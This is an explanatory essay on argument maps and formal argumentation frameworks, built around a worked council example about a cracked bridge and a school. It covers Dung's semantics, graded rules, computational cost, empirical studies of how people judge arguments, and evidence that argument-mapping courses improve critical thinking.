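# Argument maps and structured debate platforms as tools for checking reasoning

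## What is an argument map, and what would count as checking an argument?

An argument map is a diagram of the reasoning for and against a claim. Boxes hold the claims, and lines between them show which claims support or oppose others. Lawyers and philosophers drew such diagrams by hand for most of the twentieth century. Programmers began building software for drawing them in the 1980s, and later built websites where strangers add reasons and objections to a shared tree of claims. Computer scientists have also built formal models that compute which arguments in a set can be accepted, given the conflicts between them.

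People want these tools to show how an argument fits together, to train them through practice to reason better without a diagram, or to judge whether an argument is good. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another, since a map can clearly show the structure of a bad argument.

One reason to draw arguments as maps is that people read them poorly in prose. Davies (2011), in *Computer-Aided Argument Mapping*, cites a study of 76 university students in which only 30% could identify the claims in a text and tell them apart from the reasons. He attributes this partly to prose itself, because the surrounding words hide the premises. He distinguishes argument maps, whose lines stand for inferences, from mind maps, whose lines mark loose associations, and concept maps, whose lines mark many kinds of relations.

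### One small argument, drawn in full

Suppose a town council has money for one large project and hears four arguments.

- A: The town should replace its bridge this year, because an inspection found cracks.
- B: The inspection instrument was faulty.
- C: A second instrument found the same cracks.
- D: The money should go to the school this year.

Sentence A contains two claims and an inference. The usual conventions, which Davies, Barnett and van Gelder set out in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, allow no reasoning inside a box. So a line replaces the word "because" and connects the conclusion at the top ("The town should replace its bridge this year") to the reason beneath it ("An inspection found cracks in the bridge").

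Argument A is still missing a premise, and Davies and colleagues teach students two rules for finding it. Under the Rabbit Rule, nothing may appear in the conclusion that was not already in the premises, just as no rabbit should come out of an empty hat. Under the Holding Hands Rule, any term in a premise that is not in the conclusion must also appear in another premise. Replacing the bridge this year appears in A's conclusion but not in its stated reason, and the cracks appear only in the reason. So the missing premise, which goes in square brackets because the speaker never said it, is: [If an inspection finds cracks in the bridge, the town should replace it this year]. Once written out, this premise looks like the weakest part of A, because towns also repair cracked bridges, or put a weight limit on them and wait.

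The stated reason and the bracketed one are linked premises, which means they support the conclusion only when taken together, so a map draws them inside one envelope. An independent reason gets its own envelope. If somebody added that the bridge is too narrow for the town's new buses, that would count in favour of replacement with or without cracks. The difference matters when someone raises an objection, because refuting one linked premise defeats the whole reason but doesn't affect the independent ones.

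To tell the two apart, Davies and colleagues ask whether the conclusion could still follow if a given claim were missing or false. The test isn't sharp. In their example, a case for a holiday in Rome, they say that the chance to visit relatives supports going even without the further claim that the family needs to make the visit. The further claim can't support the trip alone. They link the two claims anyway.

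B objects to the step from the report to the bridge's condition, without denying that an inspector reported cracks. To show where B applies, the map needs more detail. The report and an unstated premise, [The instrument reports cracks only where there are cracks], now jointly support an intermediate conclusion, "The bridge has cracks". That conclusion and [The town should replace a cracked bridge this year] jointly support the conclusion at the top. The map uses five boxes for one sentence of prose. How much detail a map needs depends on who is arguing. Goodwin (2000), drawing on her experience of teaching with such diagrams, writes in *Wigmore's Chart Method* that a step needs drawing only where there is a definite doubt for it to overcome. By that standard, the step about the instrument didn't need drawing before B, because nobody had doubted the instrument.

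C is a rebuttal, meaning an objection to an objection. A second instrument's reading doesn't strictly show that the first instrument worked, so the mapper could instead treat C as an independent reason to believe in the cracks. B might then be true without undermining the case for the cracks. But if B means that the cracks were an artefact of a bad instrument, C counts directly against B. The rest of the example treats C this way.

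D raises no doubt about the bridge at all. It conflicts with A only because the money covers one project, and the conflict runs both ways: A is as much an objection to D as D is to A. In a tree with a single conclusion at the top, D has to hang underneath as though it were a mere complaint about the bridge. One can avoid this by drawing an arrow for each attack, where an attack is the relation between an argument and another that it counts against:

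C → B → A ⇄ D

Formal argumentation frameworks start from a picture like this one, and compute from the arrows alone which of the four arguments stand.

### What the successive tools were meant to show

Davies and colleagues trace the idea of diagramming arguments to Richard Whately's *Elements of Logic* in the 1820s, though few people took up his notation. John Henry Wigmore, a law professor at Northwestern University, produced the first elaborate scheme in 1913. He wanted judges and lawyers to be able to "rationally determine the net persuasive effect of a mixed mass of evidence" (quoted in Leclerc, Verges and Vial, 2022). In his charts, squares stand for testimony, circles stand for most other facts, and vertical lines run upwards from evidence to what it supports. Triangles to the left of a fact stand for attempts to explain it away, and the answers to those attempts appear to the right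 of the fact.

One of Wigmore's sample charts covers a murder trial in which the accused, Umilian, supposedly wanted revenge on the dead man for trying to stop his marriage with a false charge of bigamy. The left side has the point that the marriage went ahead, so his anger should have faded. The right side has the reply that the two men stayed in daily contact, so he must have stayed resentful. Wigmore wanted to put everything a juror has to weigh, including doubts, into one view, but as Goodwin quotes him, the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be". His method had almost no influence for decades, and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley independently developed the now standard tree of numbered claims, which he published in 1950.

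The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model in 1958 that gives the warrant its own slot. The warrant is the general rule that justifies moving from the facts, which he called data, to the claim. In the bridge case, the data are the reported cracks and the warrant is that instruments of this type find cracks reliably. Backing for the warrant might be a calibration record. A qualifier such as "presumably" weakens the claim, and a rebuttal gives the conditions under which the inference fails, such as a faulty instrument. Toulmin's "rebuttal" is close to what mappers call an objection. Wigmore had wanted to keep warrants off the chart almost entirely, for reasons discussed below.

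Planners also often disagreed about which question they were answering. In 1970 Werner Kunz and the design theorist Horst Rittel proposed an issue-based information system (IBIS) to record such disputes. People start with an open issue, list positions under it, and list the arguments for and against under each position. The council's issue would be how to spend this year's money, with the bridge and the school as rival positions, which suits A and D much better than a tree does. Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman put IBIS on a computer screen as gIBIS in the late 1980s. *Providing Argument Support for E-Participation* (Macintosh, Gordon and Renton, 2009) describes gIBIS as perhaps the first computational model for visualising arguments. A large utility company in California used a successor, QuestMap, as an organisational memory.

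The next programs were for students. In *Software*, Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher and a co-author of the teaching guide with the Rabbit Rule, dates his programs Reason! to 1998, Reason!Able to 2000 and Rationale to 2006. A listing by NAGT, an American association of geoscience teachers, describes Reason!Able as a tool for building "argument trees" in which colours and animations show both the structure and the user's evaluations. Rationale was based on the idea that people can't hold a long argument in their heads. Van Gelder (2007) calls such a program an external memory for reasoning, since a computer can keep a structure of any size stable while a person works on one part of it.

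The entrepreneur Errikos Pitsos launched Kialo, a site for public debates, in 2017 after six years of development. Harvard's *Can Kialo turn online shouting into enlightened debate?* presents it as a response to comment sections where balanced discussion turns into shouting. The site sorts a dispute into a tree of pros and cons on which users vote, so a newcomer can see the range of reasons without reading the thread. Its classroom version, Kialo Edu, has the more modest aim of helping students "visualize and reflect on each step of an argument".

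### What a checker does

None of these designers set out to build a checker like the ones mathematicians now have. A checker is a procedure that distinguishes good work from bad with little effort and without trust in whoever produced it. The standard example is a proof assistant such as Lean. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, tests every step against a fixed list of rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof that took years to find may take minutes to check, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and the axioms and kernel have to be sound, but nobody needs to trust the proof's author or even understand the proof.

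One could put the bridge argument into Lean. Let r stand for "the inspection reported cracks", c for "the bridge has cracks" and m for "the town should replace the bridge this year". The premises are then

r,  r → c,  c → m

and m follows by using the same rule twice: from p and "if p then q", infer q. Lean would accept this at once, and the council would be no further on. Everything its members disagree about now sits in the two conditionals, which Lean takes as given.

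Wigmore made much the same objection to warrants. He argued that a lawyer can always turn an inference from evidence into a valid syllogism by adding a generalisation, but that this "would be useless" because the court must then decide whether to accept the generalisation. Goodwin thinks he overstated the point, since advocates do defend such generalisations in court. The bridge example partly supports her, because nobody had to think about repair until the bracketed premise was written down. Spelling out the premises helps people see what to check, but someone still has to check it.

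New information also affects proofs and ordinary arguments differently. If we add B to the premises above, m still follows, because in the logic of proofs a further premise never cancels a conclusion. It would be foolish for a council to reason this way. Macintosh and colleagues call ordinary arguments defeasible because their conclusions are only plausible, and a better counter-argument or an untenable hidden premise can defeat them. Douglas Walton, the argumentation theorist whose account they follow, goes further and makes validity depend on whether the argument advances the dialogue in which someone offers it, which no kernel checks. An argument for the school may be in order while the council is collecting options and out of order once it has struck the school off the list.

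Davies and colleagues, one of whom made the mapping program Rationale, say that mapping software neither analyses texts nor checks validity. It also doesn't check that each box contains a claim, and without a teacher students put two claims or half a sentence in a box. Davies (2012) regards this looseness as a strength. He calls mapping "semi-formal" and borrows van Gelder's image of a "sweet spot" between everyday sloppiness and formal techniques too rigid for most subjects. That description is fair, and the compromise may be right for a classroom, but mapping lacks the fixed rules that let users of the proof assistant Lean ignore who wrote a proof.

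### What a check of the bridge argument would have to cover

An argument map can't show whether its premises are true, so someone has to check them separately. Every line of support ends at a measurement, a document or a person's word, and Rationale has special icons for these endpoints. Whether an endpoint is good enough depends on the claim. Davies and colleagues would take a housemate's word that there is no milk in the fridge, but not that lizards run the government. Wigmore, who charted trial evidence, had endpoints that were easier to agree on. Everyone in the courtroom can agree that a witness said something, even if they disagree about whether she was right, and a chart-maker can see whether every line ends in testimony or in something the jury has seen. In the council example, people could similarly agree that a report exists and mentions cracks, but that wouldn't settle much.

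True premises may also give no support. Davies (2012) repeats an example from research on students, the argument that people should be allowed only two children because children are small. College students could distinguish arguments like this one from sound arguments and bare assertions with only 66% accuracy. The collection of argumentation schemes by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno is the nearest thing to a rulebook. It describes about 96 common patterns of argument, each with critical questions. For an argument from expert opinion, one question is whether the expert is biased. The questions are useful, but a person has to answer them, and particular fields can add schemes without limit.

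Unlike the steps of a proof, the reasons in an argument can support a conclusion more or less strongly. Wigmore had marks for strong, weak and doubtful inferences, and Reason!Able used colours, but both record what the user already thinks. A map does help show what follows from a judgement. Once somebody judges that B succeeds, anyone can see that the inspection no longer supports replacement and that the point about the buses is unaffected.

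Finally, an argument may leave out something relevant. Goodwin contrasts two ways of judging an argument, by the quality of its parts and by how well it stands up to objections. She illustrates the second with a case adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian, in which someone argues that a man was involved in a stabbing because he has blood on his cloak. The implied generalisation, that people with bloody cloaks have usually been at a stabbing, is probably false, but the argument still has some force. One can test it by raising other explanations. The man might have sacrificed a chicken, but a neighbour says he is an atheist who never sacrifices. He might have had a nosebleed, but a doctor has found nothing wrong with his nose.

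This method is only as good as the list of explanations, and nothing on the chart shows when the list is complete. Wigmore gave no rule for when to stop adding to it. Goodwin mentions a student's chart 37 feet long and another with 613 numbered propositions. She also found that charts work poorly for a rival story that explains all the evidence at once, such as that someone else did it and framed the accused. The council's four arguments fit on one line and include a challenge to the instrument, an answer to that challenge and a competing use for the money, but nobody has proposed repairing the bridge.

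## How do formal argumentation frameworks decide which arguments stand?

Once someone has chosen a rule for reading the arrows in the bridge example, the arrows are enough to compute which arguments stand. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) supplied the theory behind such computations, and most later formal work on argument builds on it. Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, wanted to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

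He illustrates it with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that his government can't negotiate with a government that doesn't recognise it. The second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either, and at that point neither can claim to have won. The first then adds that her government is a terrorist one, which would excuse the refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won. The verdict depends only on which arguments count against which, so reaching it requires no opinion about diplomacy or terrorism.

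### Sets of arguments that can defend themselves

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, Args, and a set of ordered pairs, Att, in which the pair (x, y) means that x attacks y. For the council:

Args = {A, B, C, D}

Att = {(C, B), (B, A), (A, D), (D, A)}

As before, A is the case for replacing the bridge, B the claim that the instrument was faulty, C the second instrument's reading and D the case for the school. In this theory, an argument has no premises or conclusion, and its status depends only on its relations to the other arguments.

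Dung defines his rules on sets of arguments because what a reasonable person can accept depends on what else she accepts. A set is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. Eight of the sixteen possible sets of council arguments are conflict-free: the empty set, the four single arguments, and the pairs {A, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}.

Being conflict-free is a weak requirement, since {B, D} meets it even though C has refuted B. A stronger requirement is that a set also defend its members. A set S defends an argument x if, for every y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {B, D} is not admissible because neither B nor D attacks C. {A} is not admissible either, because B attacks A and A does not attack B. Adding C fixes this, because C attacks B. The admissible sets are the empty set, {C}, {D},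 {A, C} and {C, D}.

{D} is on this list because Dung's definition lets an argument defend itself by attacking its attacker. The school and the bridge compete for the same money, so the case for the school counterattacks the case for the bridge.

### Three rules and their verdicts on the bridge

The grounded rule is the most cautious of Dung's rules. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. One starts with the empty set, which defends only the arguments that nothing attacks, and applies F repeatedly until the set stops growing. The result is the grounded set, the smallest S for which F(S) = S. For the council this takes one step:

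F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {C}

The grounded rule accepts C because nothing attacks it, and rejects B because C defeats it. A and D attack each other and C attacks neither, so the rule leaves both the bridge and the school undecided. In the quarrel between the two countries, the same rule first accepts the charge of terrorism, which nobody has answered. It then accepts the first speaker's original argument, because the charge defeats the only reply to it.

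The preferred rule can accept more arguments. A preferred set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. The preferred sets here are {A, C} and {C, D}, while {C} and {D} don't qualify because each fits inside a larger admissible set. A councillor could hold either preferred set as a position without contradiction. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one preferred set and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. C is accepted in both senses, A and D only credulously, and B in neither. Dung's example of a standoff like the one between A and D is Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican and so presumably not one.

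A stable set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it, so it leaves nothing undecided. Both {A, C} and {C, D} are stable. Every stable set is also preferred, but some frameworks have no stable set. Dung's smallest example is a single argument that attacks itself, such as a speaker's claim at the council meeting that nobody there should be believed. The set containing this argument isn't conflict-free, and the empty set doesn't attack it, so neither is stable. Every framework has at least one preferred set, though it may be empty.

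These rules agree on any finite framework without cycles, meaning that no chain of attacks leads back to its starting point. Such a framework has exactly one preferred set, which is also the only stable set, a result of Dung's that *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) restates. It is also the grounded set. Without D, the council's framework is the chain C → B → A, and every rule accepts A and C. The rules disagree only because of the two-way arrow between the bridge and the school. It is harder to tell when rules agree in frameworks with cycles, and *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) approaches this question through the paths in the graph. It also lists another cautious rule, the "ideal" one, which takes the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred set. For the council, that set is again {C}.

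When people draw a debate as a tree of claims and objections, with every arrow pointing upwards, the tree has no cycles, so the choice among Dung's rules makes no difference. The choice starts to matter when proposals compete, as they do in most decisions.

Dung wrote that the correctness of his theory can't be proved formally and that one can only offer convincing examples. As examples, he showed that several existing systems for reasoning with incomplete information, and solutions to some problems in game theory, are special cases of it. These results are good evidence that he had found a common structure, but they don't show which rule a council should use.

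### A rule that gives numbers

All of these rules sort arguments into a few bins. Other rules give each argument a value between 0 and 1, on the idea that an attack weakens an argument by an amount that depends on the attacker's own strength. In one simple version, the value v of an argument x is

v(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the values of x's attackers)

Nothing attacks C, so v(C) = 1. C is B's only attacker, so v(B) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The values of A and D depend on each other:

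v(A) = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + v(D))

v(D) = 1 / (1 + v(A))

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(A)² + v(A) = 2/3, whose positive solution is about 0.46. Then v(D) is about 0.69. The verdicts so far compare as follows.

| Rule | A: replace the bridge | B: faulty instrument | C: second instrument | D: fund the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | undecided | rejected | accepted | undecided |
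| Preferred, in at least one set | accepted | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| Preferred, in every set | not accepted | rejected | accepted | not accepted |
| Graded | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 |

The three rules would give the council different results from the same facts and arrows. The grounded rule would give no recommendation about the money, the preferred rule would show that the council could defend either project, and the graded rule would favour the school.

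In the graded verdict, D comes out ahead only because of B. If nobody had questioned the instrument, A and D would each have a value of about 0.62. Raising the objection and then refuting it lowers A by 0.16 and raises D slightly. B, which all of Dung's rules reject, even scores above A. More refutation only partly restores A. If nine separate instruments had confirmed the cracks, and each counted as an attack on B, A would rise to 0.58, still behind D at 0.63. Under this rule, someone could defeat the bridge just by raising a lot of poor objections to it.

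The underlying principle is that an argument nobody has attacked is better than one that was attacked and then defended. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, report that six graded rules in an earlier comparison all follow it, though some other graded rules don't. Apart from appeals to experiments, the only defence of the principle they could find was that it is natural. The principle has some merit, since an argument that has been attacked may be more likely to have other weaknesses. But it penalises a defended argument however weak the objection was.

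### What it costs to compute

The grounded rule takes little computation. Each round either adds an argument or ends the procedure, so a framework with n arguments needs at most n rounds, and each round requires only a pass through the list of attacks. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the framework, and a laptop can handle very large frameworks.

Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred set is an NP-complete problem. Nobody knows a method that solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. But if somebody offers {A, C} to show that A is defensible, it takes only a few steps to check that the set is conflict-free and defends its members. This check is enough to show that A belongs to a preferred set, because Dung proved that every admissible set lies inside a preferred one.

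Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred set is harder still. The problem is complete for a class called Π₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is larger than NP. A counterexample would be a preferred set without the argument, but confirming that a set is preferred requires ruling out every larger admissible set that contains it. The number of preferred sets can also grow exponentially. Twenty separate standoffs like the one between the bridge and the school produce 2²⁰ preferred sets, more than a million. A program can handle unconnected standoffs one at a time, but arguments in a long dispute are usually connected.

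Computational difficulty doesn't matter for a council debate with four arguments, but it would if a program produced maps with thousands. It is also a reason to ask whoever defends a position to supply the defending set. The checker then only has to confirm that the set works, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof it didn't have to find. No certificate that can be checked as quickly is known for the stronger claim that a position is the only defensible one.

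### What richer systems add

Dung's framework takes the arguments and the arrows between them as given. ASPIC+ helps construct both. In *Debating Technology for Dialogical Argument*, Lawrence, Snaith and colleagues (2017) describe it as an account of arguments with internal structure, from which one can derive and evaluate a Dung-style framework. The user enters premises and rules of inference, and a program chains them into arguments, finds the conflicts and draws the arrows. Lawrence and colleagues use an online tool called TOAST for this.

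In ASPIC+, an attack can target an argument's premises, inferences or conclusion. Someone could attack a premise of A by arguing that the inspector never went near the bridge. B attacks A's inference from the report to the cracks. Someone could attack A's conclusion by arguing that a team of divers examined the bridge and found no cracks. The target affects whether the arrow runs one way or both ways. Nothing in A counts against B, so the arrow between them runs one way, from B to A. The divers' finding and the inspector's finding contradict each other, so that arrow runs both ways unless the user states that one source is better. ASPIC+ allows such preferences, but a person has to supply them.

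ASPIC+ also treats the parts of an argument as arguments. The report of cracks is a small argument on its own, and any argument that defeats it also defeats every argument built on it. Someone drawing a framework by hand can easily forget an arrow for one of these defeats.

Another extension, the bipolar framework, adds links for support. In a plain Dung framework, one argument can help another only by attacking its attackers, so the result depends heavily on how the mapper treats C. Suppose the mapper treats C as an independent reason to believe in the cracks, which is its most natural reading, but can draw only attack arrows. C then attacks nothing, B stands unchallenged and defeats A, and the school wins over the bridge under every one of Dung's rules, with {B, C, D} as the single preferred set. A bipolar framework can represent C as a reason for A, but it also needs a convention for what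 support does, because an argument should fall if it loses a linked premise but survive the loss of an independent reason.

Carneades, a system that Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton designed mainly for legal evidence, adds standards of proof. Courts require more evidence for some claims than for others, and Carneades lets the user set a standard for each claim. Under the lowest standard, a claim passes if at least one applicable argument supports it. Under a preponderance standard, the strongest argument for the claim has to outweigh the strongest against it. A strict standard called dialectical validity allows no applicable argument against the claim. People again have to judge the weights. Suppose they give the second instrument's reading 0.6 and the divers' finding 0.4. The claim that the bridge has cracks then meets the preponderance standard but fails the strict one. Separate standards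 suit institutions, since a council might reasonably want less evidence to close a bridge for a week than to replace it.

### Do people judge arguments as the rules do?

Researchers have compared the rules with human judgement since 2010. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues began with the chain C → B → A in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement* (2010). They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave each 18 short problems. In one set, argument A was that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. B was that the battery has just been changed, so it works. C was that the garage was closed that day, so nobody changed the battery. Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true) when shown A alone, A and B, and all three.

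Average confidence was 5.9 for A alone, fell to 4.0 after B, and rose to 5.2 after C. Dung's rules predict this pattern, but they also predict a full recovery, because C defeats B. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that people in such experiments hold back their own doubts until the experimenter raises one, and then other doubts come in too. Their control data suggest a simpler explanation. A separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion at 5.1 alone and 4.1 with C present. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so C had made B doubtful without refuting it, and A would be expected to recover only partly.

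Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues recruited 130 people for an online replication, and the 103 who finished showed nearly the same pattern, rating A's conclusion 5.61 after A alone and 5.21 after the full exchange. The researchers also tried to remove the effect. A second group saw all three arguments at once and rated A's conclusion 5.12, no higher than the first group's final rating. A third group first read the general rules behind the examples, such as that a car will halt if its battery is not working. Their ratings were higher throughout but still dropped from the first stage to the last. Neither result fits the idea that people consider other objections once one is voiced.

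This is weak support for graded rules at most. The formula above also yields a partial recovery, giving A the values 1, 0.5 and about 0.67 at the three stages. But A regains only a third of what it lost, whereas Rahwan's participants regained about 63% (1.2 of 1.9 points), and little can be concluded from comparing a seven-point scale with a formula.

The participants may also have had a different graph in mind. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, tested this by showing Rahwan's arguments to 27 students and 14 researchers in formal argumentation. Rahwan and colleagues had meant the attacks to run one way, but only 17% of the students' judgements and 44% of the experts' agreed, and most participants saw two-way attacks. Their reading is reasonable, because a battery that isn't working is some reason to doubt that anybody has just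 replaced it. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues show in ASPIC+ that once the premises count as arguments of their own and the conflicts run both ways, A no longer belongs to every preferred set. The preferred rule would then predict lower confidence in A at the end.

Rahwan and colleagues ran a second study, with 47 people, on a case where the grounded and preferred rules disagree. For example, argument A is that Cody can't escape by flying, because Cody doesn't fly. B is that Cody is a bird, so Cody flies. C is that Cody is a rabbit, so not a bird, and D is that Cody is a cat, so not a bird. B attacks A, C and D both attack B, and C and D attack each other. The grounded rule accepts nothing, because it starts from arguments with no attacker and here every argument has one. The preferred sets are {A, C} and {A, D}, and A is in both. Participants' confidence in A recovered as much in this case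 as in the simple chain, which favours the preferred rule. The evidence is modest, because the study compared two groups of about two dozen people and the conclusion rests on finding no difference between them.

Two later experiments with better-tested materials reached opposite conclusions. In the 2018 study, 130 students at the University of Luxembourg judged arguments in frameworks of three to five arguments, first alone, then in a group discussion, then alone again. The preferred rule predicted their final answers better than the grounded rule did. A newer rule, CF2, may have done better than both. It splits the graph into clusters of arguments that attack each other in circles, then works down through the clusters, picking a largest possible conflict-free set in each and removing whatever the chosen arguments defeat. CF2 gives the same two sets as the preferred rule for the bridge. It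 differs when three arguments attack each other in a ring, but only 25 of the students saw such a case.

Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, then gave 61 students a harder task. The students imagined looking for buried treasure on an island where the islanders name different places to dig and call each other untrustworthy. Greg, for instance, says that Hans is not to be trusted, and Hans says the same of Irina. The task used twelve frameworks of three to eight arguments each, with 60 arguments in total. CF2 matched 75.46% of the final answers, the grounded rule 74.97% and the preferred rule 68.42%. Random answering would match 33%. On the arguments where the rules' predictions differ, CF2 and the grounded rule each did significantly better than the other four rules compared, with no significant difference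 between the two.

The preferred rule predicted people's judgments better than the grounded rule in 2018 but worse in 2019. This is probably partly because the 2019 students used two different strategies. Some used a simple one that the grounded rule predicts very well, and others used a more laborious one that mostly fits CF2. On harder problems, more people may choose the simple strategy and mark every argument in a tangle as undecided. An average over both groups is a poor guide to how any one person reasons.

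Cramer and Guillaume call someone's judgement of an argument coherent if it fits that person's judgements of its attackers. A coherent judge accepts an argument after rejecting all its attackers, rejects it after accepting one of them, and doesn't accept it while undecided about one. The students were more uniform here, with 86.7% of responses in the island study coherent. The basic idea of attack and defence seems to come naturally, at least to students who have just had it explained. *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, an older comparison by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, also found that people's judgements matched the formal theory in most cases.

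The island students, however, saw the finished graph next to the text, were told to trust every islander by default, and discussed the problems with others. Even with that help, about a quarter of their answers departed from the best rule. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, gave people less help. Their participants read dialogues in five stages and said at each stage how much they agreed with the statements, why, and how they thought the statements were related. People drew different graphs from the same dialogue, often not the one the experimenters had intended. Some were sure that two statements were connected but not whether one supported or attacked the other. Participants also saw positive links that attack arrows can't express, used finer degrees of agreement than accept, reject and undecided, and relied on knowledge they didn't always disclose.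 Polberg and Hunter call their results indicative because the study was exploratory. They recommend adding support links, along with probabilities for how strongly a person believes an argument and for which graph that person has in mind.

A rule for how people ought to judge arguments can still be right if people judge them differently. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason badly about probabilities, and nobody takes that as a refutation of probability theory. Rahwan and colleagues also have in mind software that argues with people, and the experiments are plainly relevant to predicting what will persuade someone. For checking arguments, the disagreement about the graph is a more serious problem than the mismatch between the rules and people's final ratings. If experts in the field read fewer than half of a set of simple attacks as their designers intended, two careful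 people could apply the same rule to the same text without error and reach opposite verdicts.

### What a computed verdict covers

Macintosh and colleagues write that argumentation aims to determine the acceptability of claims, rather than their truth. In a Dung framework, acceptability depends only on the attacks between arguments. C does best under every rule, with a full 1 on the graded scale, only because nobody has attacked it. If C's author had made up both the second instrument and its reading, the result would be the same until somebody objected. The framework can't distinguish an argument that survived a search for objections from one that nobody examined.

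The verdict is just as sensitive to arguments that nobody has made. Suppose a councillor argues that repairing the bridge would make it safe for years, so cracks are no reason to replace it now. This argument, E, attacks A, and A does not attack it back. The grounded procedure now accepts C and E in the first round, which defeats B and A. In the second round it accepts D, because D's only attacker has been defeated. The only preferred set is {C, D, E}, which is also the only stable set. The graded rule gives D about 0.77 and A about 0.31. Rules that gave different results about the money before E was added now all favour the school, even though the earlier computations were correct for the arguments they included.

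## Does practice in argument mapping improve individual reasoning?

Argument-mapping courses train students to see how the claims in a text are connected, something that participants in the experiments on formal argumentation often found hard. Teachers also hope that, after enough practice, students will reason better about arguments without a diagram.

The strongest evidence for this hope comes from the University of Melbourne, where Tim van Gelder and his colleagues built a one-semester course around the program Reason!Able. They treated reasoning as a skill that improves only with a lot of deliberate practice, which means exercises of rising difficulty with feedback on each attempt. Students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test (CCTST), a multiple-choice test with 34 questions, at the start and end of the course, and their scores rose by about 20%. Tests differ in length and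 difficulty, so researchers convert such gains into effect sizes:

d = (mean score after − mean score before) / standard deviation of scores

The Melbourne students improved by about 0.87 standard deviations (d). Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009), in *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, put the test's standard deviation at 4.45 questions, so the typical student answered almost four more questions correctly than before.

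*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies of this kind from Australia, Europe and the United States, giving larger studies more weight. The average gain was about 0.7. It was 0.85 in the 15 studies van Gelder classed as high-intensity, which implies roughly 0.5 for the other eleven if the studies were of similar size.

Van Gelder then compared these gains with what students might have gained anyway. One meta-analysis found an effect size of 0.11 for a semester at college with no special teaching. Subtracting that leaves about 0.6 for mapping courses in general and 0.7 for the intensive ones. Abrami and colleagues' 2008 meta-analysis of 117 studies found an average effect of 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching of all kinds. Van Gelder concludes that intensive mapping is among the most effective known ways to speed up gains in critical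 thinking at college.

### Do these figures compare like with like?

All 26 studies tested students before and after a mapping course, so the comparison with other students comes from other people's research. Van Gelder says nobody had run the study he would most like to see, which would randomly assign many students to two critical-thinking courses that differed only in the use of maps and then give both groups the same test. Universities find it hard to run two versions of a course and harder to assign students to them at random.

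He doesn't say whether the 0.34 is a gain over a course or a lead over a control group. If it is a lead, it already excludes ordinary growth at college and should be compared with 0.6 instead of 0.7. The ambiguity matters little, because Butchart and colleagues report an earlier estimate by van Gelder, based on gains over a semester, that is about the same (0.3).

The larger problem is that an intensive mapping course differs from an average critical-thinking course in more than its diagrams. In van Gelder's high-intensity studies, mapping was the central activity, students had a lot of homework, and the instructors were highly proficient. The 0.34 is an average over many kinds of courses with widely varying results. Isolating the contribution of the maps would require a comparison with courses that had as much homework and equally good teachers but no maps.

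Students' motivation can also change their scores a great deal, according to research van Gelder cites. The Melbourne course gave students up to 5% of their grade for the better of their two results. At Monash University, where Butchart and colleagues used the same test, the scores didn't count towards the grade. This difference could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two universities, since a student who tries only on the second test will seem to have learned a lot.

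### The Princeton seminar

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) added a control group and a better test in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Between 2013 and 2017 they taught a 12-week seminar to 105 first-year students at Princeton, in seven classes of fifteen. Students worked in twos and threes to map passages from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". Three instructors helped them but rarely explained the readings. Each week the students also mapped new passages on their own, revised their maps after comments, and received written feedback on the finished work. The course aimed for at least ten hours of argument analysis a week, whereas the Melbourne students averaged ten hours of mapping in Reason!Able over the whole semester, according to Butchart and colleagues.

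The 56 control students were also first-years at Princeton. Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students at random, so they mainly recruited controls who had wanted to join the seminar but found it full. The two groups had similar intended majors and admission scores. Both groups took logical-reasoning sections from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, at the beginning and end of the semester. Half of the students took form A first and half form B, so that a difference in difficulty between the forms wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

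Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the beginning. Control students gained 0.48, which was small enough to be chance. Cullen and colleagues report the difference as d = 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). They say the improvement roughly matches the difference between the median LSAT scores at a top-10 and a top-30 American law school.

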